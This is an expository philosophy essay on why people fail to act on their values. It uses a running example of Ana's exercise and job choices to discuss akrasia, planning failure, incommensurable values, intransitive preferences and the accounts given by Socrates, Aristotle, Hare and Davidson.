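# The gap between an agent's values and its actions: weakness of will, planning failure and the limits of predicting behaviour from values

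## From values to actions, and where the path can break

The gap between an agent's values and its actions is the difference between what the agent treats as worth having or doing and what it does. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually an individual person, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Philosophers study the gap mostly as a puzzle about rationality, while economists and psychologists try to model and measure it.

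People infer actions from values and values from actions all the time, and either inference can be wrong. A manager who knows that an employee values honesty expects an honest expense report, but valuing honesty does not guarantee honest conduct. A neighbour who sees someone cycle to work in the rain every day concludes that the cyclist cares about the climate, but he may have lost his driving licence.

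Ana says she values her health, but she does not exercise. Her friends find this odd and disagree about what it means. Going through the steps between valuing something and acting on it helps show what they could be disagreeing about.

### The steps from a value to an action

A value is something an agent treats as worth having or doing across many situations. This breadth distinguishes values from attitudes and norms. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one action, object or situation. People also rank their values, and most actions bear on several at once. Going to church might serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, independence and novelty.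 On Schwartz's account, the trade-off among these values guides the action, and the weight of each value depends on how important it is to the person and how relevant it is to the action. Relevance also affects whether a value comes into play at all. Ana could rank health very high and still not think of it when a colleague asks her to stay late.

Valuing something is different from wanting it. In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to injure his opponent but places no value on doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person sees some good in what she wants but wants it more strongly than she thinks it deserves. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would say define a good life, if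 she were calm and not deceiving herself. He concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a worked-out conception of this kind, though everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

When an agent combines her values with her beliefs about the facts, she can reach a verdict about which available option is best overall, which philosophers call her better judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), "better" describes what the judgment is about, not its quality, so a better judgment can be hasty or false. It is also a judgment about the options as a whole. In the entry's example, Jimmy chooses chocolate mousse over dry cereal while knowing that the cereal is healthier. He has not acted against his better judgment, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert even when health is taken into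 account. Similarly, if Ana believes that running is healthier than finishing a report but finishes the report, she may have done exactly what she thought best.

After judging what to do, an agent still has to form an intention, which is a commitment to do it. The philosopher Michael Bratman has given the best-known account of this commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman holds that an intention controls conduct, whereas a desire only influences it. The agent tends not to reconsider her intention, and she reasons from it to work out what else she has to do. She can have the intention well before she acts on it. In one of the entry's examples, someone intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book.

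A plan is the set of steps by which an agent means to reach what she intends. Bratman writes in *Two Faces of Intention* that "we are planning creatures." Most plans start out partial. On Monday Ana's plan may be only to go to the gym on Thursday, and she has to settle what to pack, which bus to take and when to go as Thursday approaches. Bratman also holds that plans should be coherent. If Ana intends to go to the gym and believes that she can only go if she intends to book a place, it is irrational for her to keep the first intention without forming the second. She can fix this by deciding to book or by giving up the gym. The standard concerns what she believes about the means, so a coherent plan can still fail if she is wrong about the gym's opening hours.

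The last step on the path is action that carries out an intention. Behaviour can also match an intention by luck. A man who intends to skip breakfast, and skips it because he forgets about it, does what he intended without acting on the intention. Similarly, if a bus strike forced Ana to walk to work for a month, the walking would do her good, but her friends could learn nothing from it about how much she values her health.

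Agents do not always go through these stages in order. Someone can wave to a friend intentionally without having planned to. Hinchman (2009), in *Receptivity and the Will*, first treats judgment, choice and action as stages of a process, then drops that assumption and analyses them as aspects of a single act. The sequence is a simplification, but it is useful because it separately names parts that can fail independently.

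### The premises behind "she values it, so she will do it"

The inference from values to actions sounds like plain common sense. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* gives a careful version of part of it: if someone judges A better than B and believes that she is free to do A, then, provided she tries to do either, she will try to do A. This principle starts halfway along the path, with a verdict already in place, and it stops at trying. Anyone who wants to get all the way from "Ana values her health" to "Ana will exercise" needs a good deal more:

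1. Ana's values, together with her beliefs, yield a verdict, and the verdict favours exercise.
2. She still holds that verdict when the time comes to act.
3. She forms an intention to do what she judges best.
4. She has a plan that would work.
5. She carries the plan out.

One of Hinchman's two kinds of break falls between judgment and intention (premise 3), and the other between intention and action (premise 5). He sets aside people who have changed their minds or forgotten, because he is interested in cases that look irrational. But someone predicting whether Ana will run also needs to account for forgetting, because she would miss the run either way.

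Premise 5 combines several conditions. According to Schumann's *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, an agent has the opportunity to carry out an intention only if she has the necessary skills, she has not forgotten what she was going to do, nothing hinders her physically or psychologically, and the time to act has come. Premise 1 is no simpler. A shorter encyclopedia article, also called *Weakness of Will*, reports the philosopher Amélie Rorty's point that an agent can go wrong at every step of her reasoning. She may adopt a principle that conflicts with her own general ends, misread her situation, or fail to draw the conclusion her premises support.

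The number of premises matters in itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five holds nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones hold. The action then follows only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An agent who is fairly reliable at every step can still perform poorly overall, without any single large flaw that explains it.

### Six explanations of why Ana does not exercise

Ana also values her work. On a typical evening she weighs an hour of running against an hour on a report that is due, and she judges the report more important. Her friends expected her to favor the run because they had heard only that she values her health. Alternatively, health and work may matter to her in such different ways that she reaches no judgment and keeps answering email by default. In both cases, premise 1 is false.

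Suppose instead that every Monday Ana judges it best to run on Thursday. On Thursday it seems better to start on Friday, and on Friday she feels the same about Saturday. Economists model this pattern as present bias, a tendency to give less weight to everything that comes later than now. Ana may never act against what she thinks best at the time. Premise 2 fails because by Thursday she no longer holds Monday's judgment.

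A third Ana does not change her mind. At seven in the evening she thinks that going out now would be best, all things considered, and nothing prevents her, but she stays on the sofa. This is akrasia, free and intentional action against the agent's better judgment at the time. If she never decides to go, the path breaks at premise 3; if she decides to go but doesn't get up, it breaks at premise 5. Hinchman thinks there are clear cases of each but many in between that fit either description equally well, so Ana herself may be unable to say which it was.

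Or she has decided, joined a gym and packed a bag, but the gym closes at eight and she gets home at half past eight. Her verdict and intention are both in place, but premise 4 fails. She may not discover the closing time until she reaches the locked door, or she may know it and never think of running before work.

Forgetting is the most mundane explanation, and it is easy to overlook. Ana means to run after work on Thursday, but she gets busy and doesn't remember until eleven at night. If someone had asked her at noon, she would have sincerely said she was going. Premise 5 fails even though she never changed her mind about anything.

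In the sixth explanation, all five premises can be true, but the starting point is false because Ana does not value her health in the way she says. She need not be lying. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, pointed out that people sometimes use words like "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. Someone who says "I really ought to exercise" may mean only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so. Watson describes a similar case, in which a person can absorb an attitude from her upbringing, express it in the language of values and feel guilty when she goes against it, without judging that the thing is worth doing. Ana's guilt about the sofa is therefore weaker evidence that she values her health than it seems.

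Watson proposes a mild test: if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value in appropriate circumstances, that would count against her having it. Ana passes this test if she keeps looking up running routes, even though she never runs. Schumann applies a much stricter test to intentions, holding that an agent who has the opportunity to act and does not cannot be said to have had the intention. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright disagreed, arguing that an agent could intend to kill a tyrant and then not do it when the time came, though he was not paralysed and had not changed his plans. How strict Schumann's test is depends on what he counts as a psychological hindrance. If the pull of the sofa is one, then Ana lacked the opportunity to run and may have had the intention after all, so the test excludes very little. If it is not, then the test rules out by definition the possibility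 that Ana decides to go and simply does not get up, which is a substantial conclusion to base on the meaning of the word "intention".

Someone who sees only that Ana is at home every evening cannot tell these six explanations apart. But the explanations support different predictions about, for example, what she would do if the gym started closing at ten.

### Declared values, inferred values and whose standard counts

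Ana's declared values are the ones she tells her friends she has. Her inferred values are the ones other people attribute to her after watching her behave. For example, a colleague who sees her at her desk at nine every night might infer that she values her career above her health. Either can differ from her actual values, because she can misdescribe herself and the colleague can misread her.

What a person honestly says she values depends on when she says it. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily affect a person's evaluations, so that she sincerely calls something worthwhile while she wants it but rejects that opinion before and afterwards. Ana may declare on the sofa that rest is what really matters, but no longer think so by breakfast. For this reason, Watson ties values to what a person would say in a cool moment.

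Some economists hold that an agent's preferences simply represent her choices or her dispositions to choose, a view called revealed preference theory. On this view, Ana prefers the sofa because the sofa is what she chooses, and there can be no gap between her preferences and her conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgment that explains choice and is distinct from it. It seems sensible to ask whether Ana acted against her preference, but the question only makes sense on this second view.

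Whether Ana has failed to act on her values also depends on her own standard, not someone else's. Her brother might think she works too much. If she has considered the matter, judged that her work comes first this year, and acted on that judgment, he disagrees with her about what is important, but she has not failed at anything she set out to do. If instead a doctor has cleared her to run, and she goes running even though she believes her knee needs another month of rest, she has failed by her own standard. The doctor would approve, but she judged that she should rest and did not.

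The six explanations differ in whether Ana fails by her own standard. She does so most clearly if she stays on the sofa against her judgment. If she forgets, or has chosen her gym badly, she falls short of something she meant to do but is not at odds with herself when it happens. If she always plans to start tomorrow, it depends on whether Monday's or Thursday's judgment sets the standard. If she puts work first, she has not failed at all. If she only says she values health, she has no such standard to fall short of, though her friends might fairly call her insincere.

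### The ideal agent of decision theory

The ideal agent of decision theory has a utility function, which gives each possible consequence a number for how good the agent takes it to be, and a probability function, which gives each possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent takes it to be. To work out the expected utility of an option *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of the option's consequence in each state *s* by the probability of that state and adds up the results: EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*). It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Its values and beliefs therefore determine what it does, except when options tie for the highest.

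This is a standard for rational preference and choice, not a description of how people behave. It does not require the agent's utilities to be good ones, so an ideal agent may care a great deal about its health or hardly at all. Arithmetic on its utilities and probabilities resolves any conflict between health and work, and there is no further step at which it could judge one option best and take another.

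An observer who took Ana for such an agent could use only her values and beliefs to explain the evening on the sofa, the start she keeps putting off until tomorrow and the run she forgot. Perhaps work matters more to her than health, perhaps she cares little about health, or perhaps she is wrong about when the gym is open.

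## Conflicting values that do not settle what to do

An ideal agent can settle any conflict between its values by weighting each value and adding up the scores, but an observer can repeat the calculation only if he knows the weights. Suppose Ana has two job offers. Job A scores 9 out of 10 on career and 2 on family, while job B scores 4 on career and 8 on family. If she gives career a weight of *w* and family the remaining 1 − *w*, job A is worth 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*, and job B is worth 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*. Job A is ahead when *w* is greater than 6/11, or about 0.55.

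Her brother knows that she values both things and that neither matters much more to her than the other. At a weight of 0.5 she takes job B (6 against 5.5), and at 0.6 she takes job A (6.2 against 5.6). If he thinks every weight between 0.45 and 0.65 is equally likely, he should put the chance of job A at about 52%, so what he knows about her values barely helps him predict her choice. Small errors in the scores also matter. If the hours in job A are a bit shorter than he thought, so that it scores 3 on family instead of 2, the threshold drops from 0.55 to exactly 0.5.

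Ana makes no mistake here. She knows how much weight she gives career and family, adds up the weighted scores and takes the job with the higher total. Her brother doesn't know her weights, though he could narrow them down by asking her about other trade-offs. Even without them, he can predict some of her choices. If her present job scores 3 on career and 1 on family, both offers beat it on both values, so he can expect her to leave whatever her weights are.

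### Values without a common scale

Worse for her brother, there may be no number to find. In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi denied that agents with competing values always have a single underlying ranking. He argued that they often have to choose without having balanced those values.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable. A difference in units alone does not make options incommensurable. The economist Amartya Sen (2016) points out in *Reason and Justice* that someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them.

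The main argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher. Someone might judge, after a lot of thought, that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better. But $1,000 doesn't seem enough to do that. If it isn't, the careers were not equally good to begin with, even though neither was better.

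At a weight of exactly 6/11, Ana's two jobs tie at about 5.8 points, and the slightest improvement to one of them breaks the tie. If she would still judge neither job better after that improvement, no single weight fits all her answers, however many trade-offs her brother asks about.

Raz also thinks that some people refuse on principle to put certain values on one scale. A man offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month will probably be indignant. On Raz's view, this is because being capable of companionship requires believing that it cannot be traded against money at all. Raz rejects the interpretation that the man ranks companionship above any amount of money. If companionship were simply worth more, everyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and Raz does not think they are. The same man might turn down the offer and still accept a well-paid posting that keeps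 him away for just as long, which would baffle someone who had calculated his price from the refusal. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a defect in a theory of value, but knowing that the convention matters helps in predicting the man's behaviour.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Some philosophers deny that incommensurable options exist. They hold that one career is better than the other, or that the two are equal, and that the person just doesn't know which. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of, since the question is only how they taste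 to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that your memory of the coffee may fade before you taste the tea, so she offers a substitute case with two dresses that you can see at once.

Chang admits that a sceptic could accept her argument about drinks but reject it for careers, where nobody has the same authority. She responds with the example of an appointments committee comparing the published work of two philosophers. The members read everything, discuss it, collect opinions from around the world and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. She argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for the alternatives. This is reasonable for past work but less convincing for Ana's job offers, because she has to guess how both jobs will turn out, and ignorance probably explains a good part of her difficulty.

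Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that job A is better than job B. This explanation has the advantage of relying on something everyone already accepts, that words can be vague. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability cannot both exist. His argument rests on what he calls the collapsing principle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers have produced many counterexamples to it. It seems safer to treat vagueness as one possible explanation than as proof that incommensurability is impossible.

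Chang's own explanation is that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a long series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone very bad, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect cannot make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable to each better sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, she concludes that a fourth must.

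Chang's argument looks a lot like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet eventually no heap is left. Chang is aware of the resemblance but argues that her case is different. Elson (2014) disagrees in *Heaps and Chains*. He argues that if "comparable" is a vague word, her argument is most plausibly another heap paradox, and that if the word is precise, her argument either assumes its conclusion or won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

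For predicting Ana's choice, the dispute matters mainly because it bears on whether more information would help. If she is ignorant, learning more about the jobs could show her which one her values favour, and her brother could predict her choice once he had the same facts. If her values are vague, incomparable or on a par, she could know everything about both jobs and her values might still favour neither, leaving him no basis for a prediction.

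### The best option and the unbeaten option

An agent that cannot rank every pair of options can still choose sensibly. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but when the agent cannot rank two options against each other, both can be maximal and neither is optimal.

In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf reasons as far as he can and still cannot say that preventing either attack is at least as good as preventing the other. Sen insists that an incomplete ranking like this can be the result of careful reasoning rather than laziness. Ashraf can still rank both outcomes above the destruction of all of Iraq. He has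 good reason to choose one of the two maximal options, but no further reason to choose one over the other.

Levi's rule is stricter. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he requires an agent to choose an option that is best under at least one evaluation she regards as permissible. Suppose Ana gets a third offer, job C, with 5 on career and 4 on family, and has not ruled out any career weight *w* from 0 to 1. Job C is worth 4 + *w*. It beats job A only when *w* is below 1/3 and job B only when *w* is above 4/5, so at every weight at least one of the other jobs is better. Levi's rule therefore forbids job C. Sen's rule permits it because neither rival is better at every weight, which makes job C maximal. Levi is concerned with compromises that are close to the worst option from every point of view. His example is a phased withdrawal from the Iraq War, offered to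 one politician who wants to stay and another who wants to leave at once. Both rules would allow a job with 7 on career and 6 on family, because it is best when *w* is between 0.4 and about 0.67.

Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, objects that Sen's rule makes hard choices too easy. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother that she can save one of her two children and must say which. Neither option is better, so both are maximal, and Sen's rule implies that she has a rationally justified choice. This is hard to believe, as Jitendranath says, but the rule correctly excludes refusing to choose, since the guard would then kill both children. Whether or not her choice was justified, someone who knew everything Sophie valued could not have worked out which child she would name.

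When an agent's ranking of her options is incomplete, an observer can at most use her values to identify a set of options she might take. Sometimes this set is small enough to be useful. With Ana's original two offers, the set contains both, so the observer learns only that she will not stay where she is.

### Outvoted by one's own values

Ana might try to avoid weights altogether by comparing options on each value and picking the one that wins on most of them. This seems sensible, and it needs only a rank order on each value. But with three values and three options it can lead in a circle. The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used observed circles of this kind to argue that in many economic situations no utility function can represent a person's preferences even approximately. His experiment involved three hypothetical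 marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Someone who prefers whichever option does better on most of her values therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so she has no favourite.

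May put these choices to 62 college students. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) reports that May showed them the partners in pairs, at different times, and did not let them express indifference. Seventeen students (27%) made circular choices. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) reports that the other 45 ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

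The 27% is only slightly above chance. Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, and two of these are circles, so students tossing coins would have gone in a circle 25% of the time. The direction of the circles is much better evidence. All 17 students whose choices formed a circle preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as majority rule predicts. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 130,000.

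Some economists attributed the result to the lack of an indifference option. But indifferent students who picked at random would have produced circular preferences in both directions. The critics would also have to assume that these students broke ties by counting how many values favoured each option, which is close to May's own explanation.

Later evidence suggests that most circles in ordinary judgments are slips. The sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to compare 13 crimes, two at a time, and say which was more serious. As Moscati recounts, Rose found 341 circular patterns, and 336 when he repeated the test two months later, but more than 90% of the circles from the first round did not recur. Rose attributed the ones that disappeared to carelessness. Those that recurred involved crimes the students had ranked very close together. However, May's partners were designed to set one value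 against another, unlike Rose's crimes. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries over which preferences might be expected to cycle. They found that a circle could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on consistent preferences and random error. So stable circles are probably uncommon in everyday choices, but carefully selected options can produce them.

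The students' rule has some intuitive appeal. Bar-Hillel and Margalit ask the reader to imagine two options ranked on twelve equally important dimensions, where one option wins on eleven. Almost anyone would be tempted to call that option better. Yet with at least twelve options, preferring whichever of two wins on eleven dimensions can also produce a cycle, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.

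Sensible rules other than counting can also produce circular preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky described an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. The employer hires the candidate with the higher score, unless the scores are less than three points apart, in which case the more experienced candidate gets the job. Suppose three candidates have scores of 115, 117 and 119 and seven, three and zero years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each pair is only two points apart and the lower scorer has more experience. But the employer prefers the third to the first, because their scores are four points apart.

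### When conflict becomes a failure

Many of the cases so far involve no gap between values and actions. Ana serves her career if she takes job A and her family if she takes job B, so she acts on her values either way. Her brother's failure to predict her choice doesn't change that. Nor would regretting the family dinners she misses show that she chose badly. The philosopher James Griffin points out that people can feel a loss whenever they give up something irreplaceable. For example, someone who clearly prefers vanilla and takes two scoops of it may still be a little sorry to miss the chocolate.

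The objection is weaker when something Ana does not care about decides what she gets. Suppose she goes by the majority of her values, meets May's three partners two at a time, and drops the loser of the first pair. If she compares X and Z first, Z wins and then loses to Y. If she starts with X and Y, she ends up with Z, and if she starts with Y and Z, she ends up with X. Whoever is left out of the first pair wins, so a friend who arranges the introductions can decide whom she marries. Someone could also charge her a small fee for each swap, which philosophers call a money pump. Jitendranath thinks an agent whose preferences form a circle may treat all the options as equally good and pick any of them. That seems fine if Ana knows she is picking arbitrarily, but if she believes Y won on the merits, she is wrong about why she chose Y.

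How options are presented can have a similar effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people gave more weight to a dimension when they had scores on it for both alternatives than when they had a score for only one. If both of Ana's job offers state a salary but only one mentions the hours, she may give salary more weight than she would if both mentioned the hours. A recruiter could therefore change her decision by removing the hours from one offer, even though she values free time just as much in either case.

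A series of choices can also go wrong even though each one is acceptable. Suppose a woman chooses a musical career over a legal one, and the two are incommensurable. Later she switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, which she also cannot rank against her music. Then she switches to a musical career slightly worse than her first. She now has a career that she herself considers worse than the one she started with, though no single step was a mistake. Broome thinks this is not irrational as long as she disowns her earlier choice when she changes course, and that it is puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once. Chang argues that someone choosing between options that are on a par can create a new reason to stick to one of them by committing herself to it. Both answers depend on something that her original values did not contain, and to predict whether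 she would switch, an observer would need to know whether she had committed herself.

Stalling is the clearest failure. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey cannot work out which of two haystacks is better and starves between them. Sen thinks one haystack was very likely better, but the donkey did not need to know which, since either was better than starving. He distinguishes rankings that stay incomplete after all further reasoning from tentatively incomplete ones, which more information or reflection might complete. In the tentative case it can make sense to wait, but only while waiting does little harm. Sen (1997) notes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. If Ana's offers lapse on Friday and she is still comparing them on Saturday, she keeps her present job, which is worse than either offer for both her career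 and her family. The only thing her brother could safely predict from her values was that she would leave, and that prediction would be wrong.

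## Acting against one's own better judgment

Ana can also judge that a run would be better and not go. In the akratic version of her evening, she still thinks this while she stays on the sofa.

Most people would say they have acted against their own better judgment (akrasia). The shorter encyclopedia article on weakness of will gives two further reasons to think akrasia is possible. Philosophers can define it without any obvious contradiction, and people hold one another responsible for it, which would seem unfair if nobody could help it. Yet if Ana is free to run and really thinks running is best, it is hard to see why she doesn't. If akrasia is impossible, friends who find her at home can conclude that either she does not really think running is best or she was unable to go.

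### Socrates' denial and Aristotle's answer

Socrates denies that akrasia is possible in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras* (1924 translation). Most people, he says, believe that a man can know what is best and not do it because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates gets his listeners to agree that the good is simply the pleasant, and that people call some pleasures bad only because they lead to pain later, such as disease or poverty. He then replaces "pleasure" with "good", so that the man does evil because good overcomes him, which sounds ridiculous. It can only mean that he accepts a larger evil in return for a smaller good. Socrates thinks this must be an error of measurement, because near pleasures look larger than they are, just as near objects do. He concludes that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody willingly pursues what he even believes to be worse. The argument works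 only if pleasure is the only good and correct measurement removes the pull of whatever is near. The second assumption is doubtful, since knowing that a stick in water is straight does not stop it from looking bent.

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that the facts plainly contradict Socrates. His own explanation is that people can have knowledge without using it. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone but not have in mind that the food in front of him is dry. Strong passions put people in a state like sleep, madness or drunkenness, in which they have their knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. They may still say the right words, as a drunk can recite Empedocles or a beginner can repeat phrases from a science he doesn't yet understand. So if Ana says from the sofa that she ought to be running, her friends can't be sure that she is using that knowledge.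 Aristotle admits that this gives Socrates much of what he wanted, since passion never overpowers knowledge in the full sense. His account explains how Ana could lose sight of what she knows, but not how she could have it clearly in mind and still stay on the sofa.

### Hare's argument that people do what they think they ought

R. M. Hare defended a modern version of Socrates' denial in *The Language of Morals* (1952). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, which applies to Ana as follows:

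1. The function of value judgments, such as "I ought to run", is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me run", answers that question.
4. So "I ought to run" entails "Let me run", and anyone who accepts the judgment must accept the command.
5. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able.
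6. So if Ana is able to run now and does not, she does not genuinely judge that she ought to.

For Hare, if Ana was able to run and did not, it follows logically that she did not judge running to be what she ought to do. This is a stronger claim than saying that conduct is good evidence of what people think.

Hare explains apparent cases of akrasia in two ways. Sometimes the person is psychologically unable to do what she thinks she ought to do, like Medea, whom he considers helpless against her own emotions. In other cases the person uses "ought" only in the inverted-commas sense, to report other people's standards.

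Both happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. In a footnote to *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), J. L. Austin imagines an ice-cream dessert served at a college's High Table, cut into one segment per diner. He is tempted to take two segments and does, without snatching them or wolfing them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he writes, and he blames Plato and Aristotle for confusing succumbing to temptation with losing control of oneself.

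Austin's example works well against Hare's explanation of Medea. It works less well against the inverted-commas explanation, because Austin says that taking two segments need not go against the diner's principles. Hare could reply that the diner saw nothing wrong with a second helping. A better counterexample would be someone, perhaps Ana on the sofa, who is calm and has worked out for herself that she should be doing something else.

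Hare thought that rejecting his conclusion would mean treating value judgments like any other judgments. Failing to do what you think best would then be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up a different one. Bratman agrees that we should not accept this, because deliberating about what is best would then have no closer connection to action than deliberating about what is chic.

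But there are positions in between. A road sign guides drivers without making them turn, so guidance seems to require less than step 2 states. According to the shorter encyclopedia article, the philosopher Michael Smith has proposed a weaker connection, on which a person who judges an act best is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Her judgment might then fail to move her, but that would be a fault in her, unlike ignoring the roundest stone.

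If Hare is right, Ana's friends can infer her judgment from her behaviour once they know she was able to run. But psychological ability is hard to check, and if they treat her staying on the sofa as proof that she was unable to run, nothing she does could count against her sincerity. Hare's view also doesn't help them predict what she will do. "Ana will do what she thinks she ought to do, if she can" is true by definition, but they can only find out what she thinks by waiting to see what she does.

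### Davidson's two judgments

The philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to keep a close connection between judgment and action while accepting that akrasia happens. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), he says that an agent acts "incontinently" in doing *b* if and only if she does *b* intentionally, believes an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, where a parent decides not to turn on the light in a sleeping baby's room, then sneezes and hits the switch.

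Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that such actions exist. But he also found two principles very plausible:

- **P1.** If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes she is free to do either, then she does *a* intentionally, provided she does one of them intentionally.
- **P2.** If an agent judges that *a* would be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together, P1 and P2 seem to rule out akrasia. If Ana judges that running would be better, P2 implies that she wants to run more than she wants to stay. P1 then implies that if she intentionally does either, she runs.

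That proviso matters because Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, distinguishes akrasia from accidie, a state in which someone recognises a good he ought to bring about but does nothing towards it or anything else he thinks worthwhile. His example is a depressed man who knows he could go to work to support his family but stays in bed. If Ana just never gets going, she may be closer to accidie, and the principles don't obviously exclude her. But if she picks a film and settles down to watch it, she stays intentionally, so the principles do exclude her.

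Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". Deliberation begins with judgments about single considerations. Ana might judge that running is better in light of her health, and that staying in is better in light of how tired she is. She can accept both judgments, but she cannot drop the "in light of" phrases, because she would then have to conclude that each option is better than the other.

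Ana then weighs her reasons together and judges that, in light of everything she considers relevant, running is better. Davidson points out that this judgment, like the earlier ones, is about which option a set of reasons favours. The unconditional judgment "running is better" does not follow from it logically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Ana's position to that of the detective Hercule Poirot, who can recognise that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty.

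P2 applies only to unconditional judgments. Davidson's akratic agent judges that *a* is better in light of all her reasons, but she does not judge unconditionally that *a* is better. She can therefore do *b* without violating P1 or P2. Davidson later identified intentions with unconditional judgments, which implies that she also judges unconditionally that *b* is better, since she does *b* intentionally. Holton's lecture handout *Akrasia* (2009) explains how she might reach that judgment. In its example, someone judges that, given all her reasons, she should refuse the cake. She also judges that, given how delicious it is, she should eat it, and she bases her unconditional judgment on the taste alone.

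Ana has not contradicted herself, but Davidson still thinks she is irrational. She violates what he calls the principle of continence, which requires agents to do what they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to them. She has a reason to stay on the sofa, because it is comfortable, but by her own judgment she lacks a sufficient reason to stay there instead of running.

Her friends can therefore no longer take her staying on the sofa as proof that she thinks her reasons favour staying in. But on Davidson's account, they can still infer an unconditional judgment from what she intentionally does.

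### Sam and the bottle of wine

Bratman tested Davidson's solution with the case of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early the next day with a clear head. A friend asks how Sam can think it best to drink when his reasons for abstaining are so much stronger. Sam replies that he doesn't think it best to drink: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

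Davidson has to say that this is not quite true. Sam may think that all his reasons favour abstaining, but he cannot think, without qualification, that abstaining is better. Yet Sam doesn't seem to have stopped where Poirot has. Poirot holds back because more evidence might turn up, while Sam isn't waiting for anything. Davidson therefore has a milder form of Hare's problem. He allows for one kind of akrasia but excludes another that seems just as real.

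It is also odd to suppose that Sam concludes that drinking is better. Henden (2004), in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, compares him to someone who thinks the total evidence makes it more probable that smoking causes cancer and concludes from this that it probably does not, which people would call lunacy. Ordinary weakness looks more like failing to act on a sensible conclusion than failing to draw one.

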